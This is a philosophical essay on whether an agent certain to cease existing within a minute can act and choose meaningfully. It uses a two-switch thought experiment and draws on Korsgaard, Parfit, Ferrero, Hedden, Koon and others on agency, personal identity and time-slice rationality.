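# Can an agent that is about to cease to exist make a meaningful choice?

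## The question and the two arguments behind it

Some agents must choose knowing that they will cease to exist almost immediately. Whether such a choice can be meaningful is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having it happen to you, and for the study of personal identity, rational decision and death. One answer is that this is an ordinary choice made by someone with little time left. There are two arguments against this view. The first is that the outcome of the choice can't matter to an agent who will no longer exist. The second, more radical argument is that the agent can't make a choice at all, because acting requires a future and the agent has none.

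We can test these doubts on an imaginary agent, the one-minute agent, which knows it will cease to exist in sixty seconds whatever it does. It can press one of two switches. The left switch gives it intense pleasure until the end. The right switch opens a door and frees a trapped stranger, who goes on living. The example doesn't depend on what sort of being the agent is or why it will cease to exist.

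### Agents, options and persistence

Luca Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* begins by contrasting things that merely happen, such as the motions of galaxies, with things that somebody does, such as a dog's chasing a ball. An agent is a being that can do things. The *Agency* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter conception, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, in which all action derives from intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. For example, suppose a woman turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she did it by doing something she meant to do.

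Some philosophers believe that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason, and others credit very simple organisms with a minimal kind of agency. A short-lived being would meet these looser standards more easily, so it is fairer to use the stricter definition, that an agent is a being that can do things for reasons. That definition sets no minimum lifespan. The one-minute agent wants the stranger out, believes that the right-hand switch will do it, and presses the switch because of that desire and belief, so a sceptic has to say what else agency requires.

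An option is something the agent could now decide on or do. Decision theorists disagree over whether options are outward acts, such as pressing a switch, or only the decisions to perform them. The difference matters for an agent that might cease to exist between deciding and moving its hand, though for most purposes it does not.

To persist is to exist at more than one time. On one account, a persisting person is wholly present at each moment of her life. On the rival account, she extends through time as a road extends through space, with a different part at each moment. Kristie Miller and Caroline West defend a version of the rival account in *Prudence and Perdurance*. They argue that an instantaneous part of a person cannot deliberate or act, since both take time, and that a whole life contains too many contradictory beliefs and desires to be what has reasons. They conclude that a short-lived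 cluster of parts, an agent-stage, makes the decisions. If they are right, the one-minute agent is less unusual than it seems, because something short-lived makes the decisions even in a life of eighty years.

Ceasing to exist differs slightly from dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) treats dying as losing the capacity to sustain oneself through one's own vital activities, and some theorists think that a person who has lost this capacity goes on existing for a while as a corpse. The one-minute agent does not continue in any such form, and after sixty seconds nothing is left of it that could act, feel or benefit.

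### Surviving a choice and leaving something behind

Talk of a choice "without a future" tends to blur two questions: whether the agent survives the choice, and whether the choice has effects after the agent is gone. Each can be answered yes or no independently of the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Effects remain after the agent has gone | No effects remain after the agent has gone |
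|---|---|---|
| **The agent lives on for decades** | A woman of thirty plants an oak and dies at eighty; the tree outlives her | The same woman, at thirty, hums a tune in the bath |
| **The agent ceases within a minute** | The one-minute agent frees the stranger | The one-minute agent takes the pleasure |

Humming moves the air, which never returns exactly to where it was, so "no effects" has to mean no effects that anyone could have a reason to care about. The purest case of an agent that neither lasts nor leaves anything behind is probably a Boltzmann brain, a conscious system formed by random fluctuations of matter that in most cases vanishes almost at once.

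Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, gives the clearest treatment of the difference between an agent surviving and its actions having later effects. He imagines "pure momentary agents", which exist, act and care only within a single moment. A moment here is the shortest stretch in which such an agent can perform one basic action, so it has some duration. Earlier events shape what these agents do, and their actions can shape events after they have disappeared, but they don't care about those events.

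Ferrero then changes one feature at a time. In the first case, the agent still lasts only a moment but can now foresee distant results and care about them. Ferrero calls its influence on those results ballistic, because it can start a chain of causes but cannot steer it afterwards. The agent can still get a good deal done by setting devices running or counting on other agents to pick up where it left off. Ferrero is willing to say that it has plans, much as engineers say that a landing on Mars did not go according to plan although nobody was steering the craft at the time. In the second case, the agent lasts but cares only about the present. Ferrero's example is a pigeon pecking at the seeds in front of it. Its foraging goes on for a long while and keeps it alive later, but as Ferrero describes it, the pigeon has no idea of this.

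So lasting longer and caring about what comes later are separate capacities, and the one-minute agent has both to some degree. In sixty seconds it can perform several basic actions, such as reaching for one switch, hesitating, and pressing the other. It can also want the stranger to live.

Ferrero adds that longer-lived agents can't act directly on a distant time either. The woman who plants the oak has no more direct control over how it will stand in a century than the one-minute agent has over the stranger's old age. Her longer life does let her come back to water the tree.

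### Four things that "no future meaning" might mean

Someone who says that a doomed agent's choice has no meaning for the future could be making any of four complaints, some of which are truer of the one-minute agent than others.

The simplest objection is that the choice has no later effects. This applies to the pleasure but not to the rescue. The objection also has little to do with how long the agent lives. In the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's doomsday case, a person will live out a normal lifespan but knows that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after her death, so many of the later effects of her choices disappear.

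A different complaint is that no effect comes back to the agent. The stranger may be grateful for fifty years, but the one-minute agent will receive none of that gratitude. This is true, and it is the complaint most closely tied to ceasing to exist, but it is less clear how much it proves. Miller and West discuss a person who spends three months painfully learning to swim for the sake of a month on a barrier reef. If persons have temporal parts, the parts that practised never see the reef. Critics of temporal parts find this repugnant. Miller and West answer that the stages that decide to practise have their own reasons for doing so and are not victims. On that view, every long-term plan is carried out by stages working for rewards that other stages will receive.

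Another objection is that the agent cannot finish what it starts. Whether that is true depends on the kind of action, as Ferrero (2022) explains in *Agency and time*. A telic action, such as building a house, aims at an end-point, so someone who dies halfway through has not built a house. Walking is atelic, which means that anyone who is walking has already walked, and stopping early does not make the walk a failure. A one-minute agent cannot build a house, but it can fully succeed at humming, looking at the sky or enjoying itself. It also has time to press a switch, which is telic but takes about a second. An awkward case is a door that takes ninety seconds to open. The agent has done everything it will ever do by the time the stranger gets out, but "it freed the stranger" becomes true only after the agent has gone.

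The last complaint is that nothing the agent does has lasting significance. Ferrero reports this as a common worry about mortal life in general, that our deeds are impermanent and this seems to make them less valuable. The complaint applies to the rescue, since the stranger will also die one day, but it applies equally to the oak and to whatever the stranger does with the extra years. It therefore doesn't depend on the agent having only sixty seconds left.

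### The argument from agency

The more radical of the two doubts can be put as a short argument.

1. To act is to commit oneself to a future.
2. An agent certain to cease has no future to commit itself to.
3. So an agent certain to cease does not really act.

If this argument is sound, the hand on the switch moves, perhaps because of what the agent wants, but the movement isn't the agent's action, so the question of whether the choice is meaningful doesn't arise.

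The best support for the opening premise comes from Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). Derek Parfit had argued that there is no deep fact that makes a person now and a person later the same. Korsgaard replies that the unity of a person is practical. You have one body to act with, so you must settle your conflicting motives, and to settle them by choosing is to identify with some principle or way of choosing as your own. People also choose things, such as careers and friendships, that make sense only over years, and even a trivial action, she writes, "takes you some way into the future." She concludes that when we view a person as an agent, we can give no clear content to the idea of a merely present self.

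Other philosophers lend weaker support. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, builds his theory of rationality around long-term ends that no single momentary action could realize. Michael Bratman, whose work Ferrero summarizes, treats intentions about the future as commitments that settle what one is to do later. Both describe how people mostly act, but neither shows that a being without long-term ends, or without intentions for next week, fails to act when it presses a switch.

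Both premises are in dispute. Ferrero's pure momentary agents act without committing themselves to anything beyond the moment. He calls them a degenerate form of temporally extended agency, but they are still agents. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, criticizes a family of Kantian replies to Parfit, and anyone who rejects Korsgaard's reply loses the best reason for thinking that an agent must identify with its future. The phrase "some way into the future" is also vague. If a second is enough, the one-minute agent still has a future when it reaches for the switch, and the premise that it has none is false. If action takes years, that premise is true, but the claim that every action involves such a commitment looks far too strong.

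The argument also has trouble with agents who don't know they are about to die. A man flips a light switch, and a second later the roof falls in and kills him. He had no future, but he certainly turned on the light, so lacking a future does not by itself stop an agent from acting. A defender will have to say that the agent's certainty of its own end prevents it from acting. The argument then becomes a claim about what someone can intend or deliberate about while believing that the end is near. Korsgaard's remarks about the merely present self do not settle that claim either way.

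### The argument from difference

The milder doubt grants that the agent acts and denies that anything rides on what it does.

1. A choice is meaningful only if its options differ in something that matters.
2. For an agent about to cease, the options do not differ in anything that matters.
3. So an agent about to cease has no meaningful choice.

The opening premise rests on an everyday thought. ISSEP's *Meaning and time*, an essay on the psychology of agents, describes choice as selecting one thing rather than another to steer events toward a better outcome. If no outcome would be better, there is nothing to steer toward. Edna Ullmann-Margalit sharpens the idea with an example. Someone offers you a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You may take one, and you would rather have one than none. You have no reason to prefer any candy to another, so if choosing means choosing for a reason,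 you can only pick one. She cites Leibniz, who held that there can be no choice among things that are absolutely indifferent. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes the definition she gave with Sidney Morgenbesser, that we choose when differences in our preferences determine which alternative we take.

By that definition the one-minute agent plainly chooses, because it prefers one switch to the other and presses the one it prefers. To reach the sceptical conclusion, a defender has to mean something more by "matters" than "makes a difference to the agent's preferences", and say that the preference itself is pointless. The candies don't support a claim that strong, and a choice may not have to matter in this stronger way to be meaningful.

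Most of the dispute, though, is about the premise that the options do not differ in anything that matters. The words "for an agent" can be read in at least two ways. They may mean that the options do not differ in what they do for the agent's own good. This is doubtful, since a minute of pleasure is better than a minute without it, and it is even harder to deny that avoiding a minute of agony is better than suffering it. Or the words may mean that nothing the agent could reasonably care about depends on the choice. Then the stranger is a counterexample, unless the defender can explain why another person's life stops being worth caring about when one's own is nearly over. The defender could reply that neither switch makes a lasting difference, but that reply would apply to everyone else's choices as well.

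### Why a minute and not a lifetime?

Every mortal agent is certain to cease to exist. The woman with the oak will be dead in fifty years whatever she chooses, so if that certainty were enough to make a choice meaningless, her choice would be meaningless too. Few people who find the two arguments tempting would accept that. A defender therefore has to explain why it matters whether the agent has a short or a long time left.

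A natural defense of the argument from agency is that actions take time, so an agent must last long enough to perform them. This is reasonable, but it makes the threshold depend on the action. A minute is too short to raise a child but long enough to press a switch, so the defense shows only that there are many things the agent cannot do, not that it does not act. The argument from difference depends on some good that takes years to arrive, such as later benefits to the agent or the completion of its projects. Such goods exist, but the two sides disagree about whether they are the only things that could make one option better than another.

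The defender can cite Ferrero, who observes that people under constant deadly threat, as in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, plan over drastically shorter horizons, and that this change can make their agency work in a qualitatively different way. A difference of degree in the time available may therefore become a difference in kind at some point. But the people in Hobbes's state of nature still choose whether to fight or run. Every long life also has a last minute, which the dying person may well know to be the last. A defender who denies that this minute contains any real choices has to say whether the last hour or the last day contained any.

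## How long an agent must exist in order to act

Acting takes time, so an agent has to exist for some minimum time in order to act. An agent that exists for one minute can act only if that minimum is a minute or less. Most of the philosophers whose work bears on this were writing about ordinary people who live for decades, and they asked whether the whole person acts or only a part of her that exists for a much shorter time.

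### Slices, stages and whole persons

If persons have temporal parts, the thing that presses a switch might be the whole eighty-year person, the instantaneous time-slice that exists as the finger goes down, or anything in between. *Prudence and Perdurance* identifies the agent as something in between, an agent-stage, because slices are too brief to act and whole persons have contradictory desires. On this view, a whole person has a desire by having a temporal part that has it. If someone longs to be a nun at eighteen but wants to avoid the convent at forty, one part of her desires to enter it and another desires to stay out, so the whole person desires both. People change their minds many times over a lifetime, which makes it hard to say what a whole person has reason to do.

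The case against time-slices is stronger than the case against whole persons. A woman can want to join a convent at eighteen and not at forty without contradiction, just as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. A defender of whole persons can say that her reasons at a given time depend on what she wants then, but this concedes a good deal, because the rest of her life no longer helps to settle what she has reason to do. The dispute hardly matters for the one-minute agent, because its wants have so little time to change that the whole agent and the agent-stage are nearly the same thing.

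Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, looks for positive reasons to think that parts of a life can act. He imagines a "mirror person" who comes into existence with exactly the body and psychology you had at the start of some five-year stretch of your adult life, lives through five years that match yours in every internal detail, and then ceases to exist. Dietz thinks this being is clearly an agent. Your five-year part is just like it, except for what comes before and after. So if being an agent depends only on what a thing is like in itself, your five-year part is an agent too.

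The premise of this argument matters more here than its conclusion. The mirror person has no future beyond its five years, and that doesn't seem to stop it from acting. The exact length doesn't seem to matter either. Suppose the mirror person matches only one minute of your life, in which you reach for a cup because you want tea. The mirror person also reaches for a cup, from the same kind of desire. If you acted in that minute, it is hard to see why the mirror person did not.

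One can resist Dietz's conclusion by denying that agency depends only on what a thing is like in itself. Ted Sider has argued that a large part of a conscious being is not itself conscious, simply because it belongs to something bigger that is. If agency works the same way, your five-year part isn't an agent. But this argument doesn't apply to the mirror person, which doesn't belong to anything bigger. A sceptic could also object that the mirror person's memories are false and that its thoughts therefore aren't really about anything. That objection depends on the mirror person's lack of a past, whereas the one-minute agent may have had a long one.

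Dietz also appeals to ordinary ways of thinking. If you travelled back in time and met your younger self, the two of you could play a two-player card game. People with long projects sometimes think of their later selves as colleagues they will have to motivate. He also borrows a story from Derek Parfit about a young Russian nobleman who signs away the estates he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the document. Years later he asks her to revoke it, and she may feel that the man asking is not the man she made the promise to. These examples are weaker evidence than the mirror person, since someone who says "I was a different person then" may not mean it literally.

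The view faces difficulties because it puts several agents in one body. A part of you that ends tonight will not enjoy the pension it pays into today, so its reasons seem to conflict with yours. Worse, Eric Olson has argued that you couldn't tell which of these agents you are, because you and your present parts have the same evidence. If their reasons differ, you also couldn't tell what you ought to do. Dietz thinks the view can survive both problems. The conflict might even explain temptation, because someone who spends the pension money may be identifying with a part that will never retire. Alternatively, if Parfit is right that psychological continuity matters and identity does not, persons and their parts have matching reasons. The one-minute agent avoids most of these problems. It has shorter parts of its own, but it has no pension to save for, and it isn't the first minute of a longer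 life that it could sacrifice or neglect.

### Lasting, and caring about what comes later

Ferrero's account of momentary agents gives a more exact idea of the minimum, because he starts with an agent that can do almost nothing and adds one ability at a time. His pure momentary agent lasts only as long as one basic action, such as bending a finger, which one does directly rather than by doing something else. He doesn't give a length in seconds, and a being that thought and moved a thousand times faster than a human would have much shorter moments. *You Only Get One Shot*, a forum post that treats "actor-moments" with one action each as more fundamental than lasting agents, similarly suggests that the length of a moment should depend on the kind of process the actor runs. If this is right, no minimum lifespan in seconds applies to all agents.

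An agent can also last through time while caring only about the present, like the foraging pigeon. Some agents of this kind can string different actions together into a long and complicated activity, with each action starting from where the previous one left things. Ferrero conjectures that most, if not all, non-human organisms are agents of this sort. He thinks they don't grasp the long activity as long. He finds something "adventitious" about it because natural selection or favourable conditions hold it together, rather than the agent's own understanding.

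We could instead give the momentary agent foresight but no more time. Besides caring about distant results, it can now see the overall structure of a course of events, including that several routes would lead to the same outcome. Ferrero compares such agents to Michael Bratman's "frictionless deliberators", imaginary beings who work through complex decisions in a single moment and without effort, and he admits that this is an idealization. If we put such an agent at the right-hand switch, it foresees the door opening and the stranger walking down the corridor and catching the evening train, and it presses the switch because of what it foresees.

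The agent's plan then guides it only once, at the press, because it has no later time at which to act. If there turns out to be a fire in the corridor, it can't send the stranger the other way. Its planning can therefore only be ballistic, with no correction after the press. Any later agents it counts on may refuse, or they may help for reasons the first agent neither endorsed nor expected, in which case the success is partly an accident.

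Lasting and foresight each make up for what the other lacks. The pigeon exists long enough to keep an activity going but has no idea what the activity is, while the far-sighted momentary agent knows exactly what it wants to happen but won't exist to see to it. Ferrero concludes that fully extended agency needs both abilities, and that even the two together are not enough. If a woman resolves in January to run a marathon in May, whether she runs still depends on how she feels about it in May. Reminding her that she is the same person who made the resolution won't settle the matter, because people remain the same person through very large changes of heart. In May she has to take up the project as her own, which Ferrero calls "temporal identification". He describes what the January self can offer as an invitation.

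This result concerns what it takes to act as a single agent over a long time, so it does not support the argument from agency. Ferrero says that his momentary agents act, and that foresight makes them better at it. On his account, an agent with more time can correct its mistakes, but it can also abandon its own good resolutions. Korsgaard doubts that a merely present self could act at all, but that is a separate dispute.

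### Hedden on rationality at a time

Some philosophers think a short-lived agent can do more than Ferrero allows. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, favours the view that the requirements of rationality apply only to time-slices. On this view, what you ought to do now depends on your present mental state, whatever your earlier and later time-slices do, so an agent doesn't need a future to choose well or badly.

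Hedden's argument rests on a theory of options. It concerns what you ought to do given your beliefs, even if they are false. If your friend has a headache and you have every reason to think some pills are painkillers, then in this sense you ought to hand them over, even if they are rat poison. We are supposed to be able to use this kind of "ought" to decide what to do, to judge when to criticize people, and to predict what a rational person will do. Hedden argues that it can serve all three purposes only if your options are things you can do and believe you can do, and if two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

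Hedden's test case is a hiker, Jane, who reaches a raging creek that she can ford. Twin Jane has exactly the same beliefs and desires but can't ford her creek. If fording is an option for Jane and not for her twin, then Jane ought to wade in and her twin ought to go home, though neither can tell which of the two she is. Hedden's solution is that your options at a time are all and only the decisions you can make at that time. Fording is therefore not an option for either hiker, but both can decide to ford.

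The mathematics of expected utility gives a further reason for looking at decisions. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × U(Oᵢ),

that is, the value U of each possible outcome Oᵢ, weighted by its probability given A, and added up. If A is "fording the creek", which includes getting across, then the probability of drowning halfway, given A, is zero. The formula leaves out the very thing that Jane is worried about.

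An agent that might vanish at any moment has the same problem. Suppose the one-minute agent isn't sure of getting its full sixty seconds. The left switch, which gives it pleasure, is under its hand. The right switch, which frees the stranger, is across the room, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will cease to exist on the way. Suppose also that it values the pleasure at 60, the stranger's freedom at 100, and vanishing on the way at 0. If its options are pressing one switch or the other, the right switch is better, by 100 to 60. If its options are deciding to press one or the other, deciding on the right switch is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, while deciding on the left is worth 60, because the agent is sure it can press that switch. The second calculation is the better guide because it includes the risk of vanishing.

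On Hedden's view, an agent that rightly decides to free the stranger and vanishes before its hand moves has still done everything that rationality required of it at that time. A long-lived person has no advantage in this respect. The woman who plants the oak can decide now to water it next summer, but the watering itself is not one of her present options, just as it would not be one of the one-minute agent's.

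Hedden also denies that sequences of actions can be rational or irrational. In his version of the Russian nobleman, a young leftist will inherit $100,000 at sixty, when he will be a fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to the left, and at sixty he will be able to send $50,000 to the right. Each donation looks best to him when he makes it, but together they cancel out and leave him with nothing. Hedden compares the young man and the old man to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose the option they prefer and get a result they both dislike. He thinks that neither need be irrational. An agent making its last decision has the small advantage that no later self can undo what it does.

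Hedden takes from Bratman the view that you can't decide to do something if you believe the decision would be ineffective. On this view, an agent convinced that it will vanish before reaching a switch couldn't decide to press it.

Several critics think that rationality doesn't depend only on time-slices. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements on mental processes, which take time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, grants that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but holds that they would derive from more basic requirements on time-slices. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans.

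In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) objects to Hedden's view that ideally rational creatures would simply get things right and would have no need to reason. Lenman imagines Professor Lucky, who arrives at all her beliefs and decisions at random and, by luck, is right every time. She meets Hedden's standard, but nobody would call her rational. Lenman adds that practical reason aims at things like a good life, which nobody has or lacks at a single instant.

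The objection about Professor Lucky also counts against very short lives. A decision that is more than luck has to come from a process that tends to produce good decisions, and that takes time, though for human beings it might take only a second or two in easy cases. The norm about plans does not apply to an agent that has no time to leave a plan unfinished. The point about a good life concerns what the one-minute agent can hope for, but the agent can still reason about somebody else's good life, such as the stranger's. The critics may well be right that an instant is too short, but the one-minute agent would still have enough time.

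### Koon's dying duplicate

*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) argues against Hedden using an agent that is about to cease to exist. For any agent at any time, say you at noon, there could be a duplicate with exactly the same mental state that ceases to exist immediately afterwards because of an unseen bus or a bolt of lightning. Even making a decision takes a little time, so the duplicate can't exercise any option. An agent has only the options it can exercise, so the duplicate has none. But if agents in the same mental state always have the same options, you have none either. The same reasoning applies to everyone at every time, so no one would ever have any options, which is absurd.

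To resolve the conflict, Koon keeps the principle that an option must be something you are able to do. Without it, he points out, we would have to blame people who die unexpectedly for failing to carry out their best option after their death. So he rejects the idea that your mental state alone determines your options. In his view, they also depend on the world around you, and in particular on what is about to happen.

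Koon argues that nobody can have an option and exercise it at the same instant. By noon it is too late to change how things are at noon, and our power to affect the world begins just after. This is his answer to the objection that a decision needn't take time, since deciding may be the instant at which deliberation ends, just as reaching a summit is the instant at which a climb ends. Hedden accepts that an ideally rational agent would need no time at all to decide and that the rest of us fall short. Koon replies that his argument would leave every human being without a single option, which is a different problem from imperfect rationality. A theory of what people ought to do is useless if they never have any options.

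The sceptic about short-lived agents gets something from this. If Koon is right, an agent with no future whatever, not even a fraction of a second, has no options and so can't choose. But the future it lacks is only the time needed to exercise one option, and the one-minute agent has that many times over. This is compatible with what I took from the mirror person, 

since what that being does in its minute depends on the minute alone, while what it is able to do at the start depends on there being a minute to come.

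Koon's argument also undermines Hedden's main reason for holding that options must be decisions. Hedden thought that only decisions would be the same for any two agents with the same mind, but the dying duplicate is a counterexample. Koon therefore allows options to include bodily movements. He proposes that an option specifies what the agent does over the next short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under its conscious control. The agent gets a new set of options as soon as it can change any part of what it is doing. Koon concedes that this gives everyone a huge number of options.

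This shows only that options needn't be decisions, and leaves open whether decisions would still be more useful to evaluate. One could argue that they would be, because we are less often wrong about what we can decide than about what we can do. Koon doubts that premise, because we often know better which simple movements we can make than which decisions we can make. The two accounts disagree about an agent that vanishes between deciding to press a switch and moving. On Hedden's account, the agent took its option by deciding, whereas on Koon's, pressing the switch was never one of its options, however sincerely it decided to.

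### The switches at four durations

Suppose that the agent knows what each switch does and already wants the stranger out, and that only the length of its existence varies.

| It exists for | It can start | It can guide | It can correct | It can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An instant** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **One basic action** | One press | The press itself | Nothing | The press |
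| **A minute** | Several actions | Its reach, and some of what follows the press | A wrong reach or a failed press | The rescue, if the door is quick |
| **A day** | Errands and plans | The rescue and the stranger's first hours outside | Mistakes that take hours to show | A letter, a journey, a promise to be back by evening |

A photograph of someone pressing a switch shows part of an action only because of what happened just before and after. An agent that existed only for that instant would have no before or after, so it wouldn't be acting, though it could still have effects, as a stone does when it blocks a path.

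An agent with time for only one basic action must already have its finger on the right-hand switch. It can't deliberate first, unless it is one of Bratman's frictionless deliberators, but it can still act for a reason, as a man does when he grabs a falling cup without deliberating. We may not be able to praise such an agent. Dietz suggests that ethical assessment may require a capacity to reflect, and that if an agent has to exist throughout at least one episode of reflection, time-slices are too short-lived to qualify. An agent that lasts for one press might fail the same test. By Koon's measure, it also gets only one set of options, because it ceases to exist before it could change what it is doing, and it has no control over the door's opening after the press.

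A minute is long enough for the choice the example describes. The agent can compare the switches, reach for the left one, change its mind and press the right one, and if nothing happens it can press harder. Ferrero uses the term "temporal self" for the centre of immediate thought and control in an agent's life, which lasts about as long as the felt present and moves forward with it. Unlike a time-slice, a temporal self has some duration, and it overlaps with its neighbours. A minute contains a succession of them, so the agent even has time to break its own resolution. If it resolves at the fifth second to press the right-hand switch at the fortieth, it depends on a later self that may by then prefer the pleasure. What the agent can correct depends largely on how long the door takes to open. If the door opens in thirty seconds, the agent can watch the stranger leave and shout directions. If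 it takes ninety and jams near the end, the agent will no longer exist, and somebody else will have to free the door.

With a day, the agent mostly gains the chance to learn from results that are slow to appear. By the afternoon it may find out that the stranger is ill and fetch a doctor, or discover that it has sent him to the wrong town and go after him. It can also make a plan in the morning and fill in the details later. It can do more to prepare for the stranger's later years than the agent with a minute could, but it has no more control over them.

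If Koon is right, each of these agents also loses its options slightly before it ceases to exist. Suppose the quickest thing the day-long agent can do, in thought or movement, takes a fifth of a second. Then it has no options in its last fifth of a second, though it may still be finishing something it started earlier.

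## Whether acting requires a future self

An agent with a minute left has time to press a switch, but if Christine Korsgaard's argument works, that may not be enough for it to act. On her view, a person becomes an agent by identifying with some way of choosing. People usually do this by looking ahead to what they will do later, and the worry is that this agent has almost nothing to look ahead to.

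### Korsgaard's answer to Parfit

Korsgaard was replying to Derek Parfit, whose *Later selves and moral principles* contrasts two beliefs about what makes someone the same person over time. Many of us assume that it is a deep fact that holds completely or not at all. Parfit thinks it consists in continuities of body and mind, and that the mental ones matter most. People remember what they did, carry out what they intended and keep some of their character, all to varying degrees. He compares this to the survival of a nation. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest changed a people and its political system, there is nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived. Parfit's view became known as reductionism. As Anomaly explains, Parfit concluded that it can be rational to care less about your own distant future if few of these continuities connect you to it.

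Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that there is no deep fact of this kind, but she tries to show that you still have practical reasons to regard yourself as one agent over time. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. You have only one body, so you have to act as one agent.
2. To choose among your desires, you have to identify with some principle or way of choosing.
3. Most of the things people choose take time, and some take years.
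4. So you have to identify with your future in order to be the agent you are now.

She supports the claim about the body with cases of people whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other. If the two halves of your brain kept sending contradictory orders to your limbs, neither half would get anything done. Conflicting desires create a similar problem. Suppose the one-minute agent wants the pleasure and also wants the stranger out. If it tries to walk toward both switches at once, it will reach neither.

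Korsgaard says that when you deliberate, it is as if there were something over and above your desires, which is you, and which chooses between them. It seems this way to you even if your strongest desire always wins in the end. Since you count some considerations as reasons, you must be relying on some principle of choice that you regard as your own. For the one-minute agent, this might be the principle that a stranger's freedom matters more than a minute of pleasure.

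Korsgaard admits that nothing so far requires a future beyond the decision. One body could contain a series of agents, each unified for a moment. So she turns to the kinds of things people choose. Careers and friendships take years, and even exercising for your health would have little point if nobody were going to enjoy the health. Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to imagine a present self that already has its own reasons and wonders whether to cooperate with later selves. In her view, the present self has no reasons until it identifies with something, which may well be a project that will take years. She thinks we are one person because we have one life to lead, whereas we normally assume the reverse.

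### How much future the argument needs

Korsgaard rejects the idea of a merely present self, and in a note she goes further and calls a momentary agent unintelligible. Her argument rests on two claims. She first claims that any action takes you some way into the future, which is true of everyone who acts, though that future may last only a second. She also claims that, to the extent that you see yourself as carrying out something like a plan of life, you need to identify with your future to be what you are now. That does require years, but it applies only to the extent that you choose in this way. A woman who hums in the bath because she feels like it isn't carrying out a plan of life.

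Neither claim shows that every action requires a long future. Korsgaard would also need the claim that nobody is an agent without something like a plan of life, and she doesn't argue for this. Her case against a self with no duration is much stronger. But that objection may not apply even to Ferrero's momentary agents, which last as long as one basic action, and it certainly doesn't apply to the one-minute agent.

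In the same note, Korsgaard suggests that the idea of a momentary experience is suspect too. A pain is worse when you have had it for a long time, and she doubts that this is only because of how it feels now. A pain can also be worse if you panic or lose your sense of humour, which depends on your character. If she is right, a minute of pleasure is more than a series of pleasant instants. But her examples show that an experience can depend on the past and on character, both of which an agent may have in its last minute, not that it depends on a future.

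Korsgaard's argument may not require the agent to survive. Suppose the man who turns on a light just before the roof falls in wanted to read, and had been working his way through Dickens for a year. He identified with that project as fully as someone who lived to finish it, and the falling roof doesn't change what he was doing when he flipped the switch. Korsgaard herself denies that we want long-term projects because we expect to live for a long time. Following Bernard Williams, she says that our projects give us reasons to survive, so our reasons for having them can't depend on how long we expect to live.

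Unlike this man, the one-minute agent knows what is coming, so it can't think of itself as someone who will visit the stranger next week. But Korsgaard requires only that the present self identify with something that will give it reasons. She says this need not be something present and will "very likely" carry the agent into the future, which leaves room for exceptions. The principle that one should help trapped people may be one. It applies to next week's emergencies as well as today's, whether or not this agent will be there to help.

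A defender of Korsgaard could object that holding a principle means letting it govern your later choices, and that this agent has hardly any left. That requirement seems too strict. A woman who has kept her promises all her life doesn't stop being a person of principle in her last minute because no more promises will fall due. It should be enough that she would keep a promise if one did fall due.

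Parfit could point out that if unity is just a matter of getting things done, groups can have it too. Korsgaard agrees, and says that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a given activity. Suppose the stranger's door takes ninety seconds to open, and a passer-by agrees to help. The one-minute agent presses the switch and ceases to exist. The door jams near the end, and the passer-by pulls it open. The pair could count as one agent, much as a state goes on acting after some of its citizens die. The rescue needs someone there for the last thirty seconds, but it doesn't have to be the one who pressed the switch.

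### Objections to the Kantian reply

Korsgaard's critics have mostly asked whether she establishes the unity of a whole human life. Anomaly reconstructs part of her argument as saying that relationships and projects require an identity that spans a significant stretch of time, and that since we have relationships and projects, we must have such an identity. The argument is valid, but what it establishes depends on what "significant" means. A meaningful relationship can last a few months, and a rewarding project can take a few weeks. So the argument shows at most that people need some continuity for as long as their projects last, which Parfit can accept. To establish lifelong unity, Korsgaard would have to assume, falsely, that projects and friendships must last a lifetime.

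Anomaly also objects that the premise about what "we" do leaves out the unusual cases that interest philosophers of personal identity, and the one-minute agent is a very unusual case. The projects in Anomaly's examples all last weeks or longer, but the same reasoning applies to shorter ones. If a project requires unity only for as long as it takes to carry out, then crossing a room to press a switch requires a few seconds of unity.

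Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, objects that many people don't have the unity Korsgaard describes. A carefree teenager may have no projects in common with the grumpy old man who will occupy his body in sixty years, and may never take the old man's interests into account. Korsgaard needs them to be one agent, because otherwise Parfit can say that the teenager may reasonably care less about the old man.

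He also attacks Korsgaard's analogy between persons and states. She claims that people who share a territory have an imperative need to form a unified state, and that the psychological functions sharing a body have an even stronger need to form a person. Bělohrad replies that Czechoslovakia split in 1993 despite its shared history, and that Quebec has held two referendums on sovereignty. He thinks people need to unite only if they need and are willing to cooperate.

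I don't think these examples do much to weaken the claim about one body, because Czechs and Slovaks could each have a country, but the two halves of a brain can't each have a body.

They are more of a problem for unity over time. The two halves of a brain have to agree, or they would pull the same arm in different directions at once. The teenager and the old man never use the arm at the same moment, so nothing forces them to agree. They need each other only if they want something that takes both of them to achieve.

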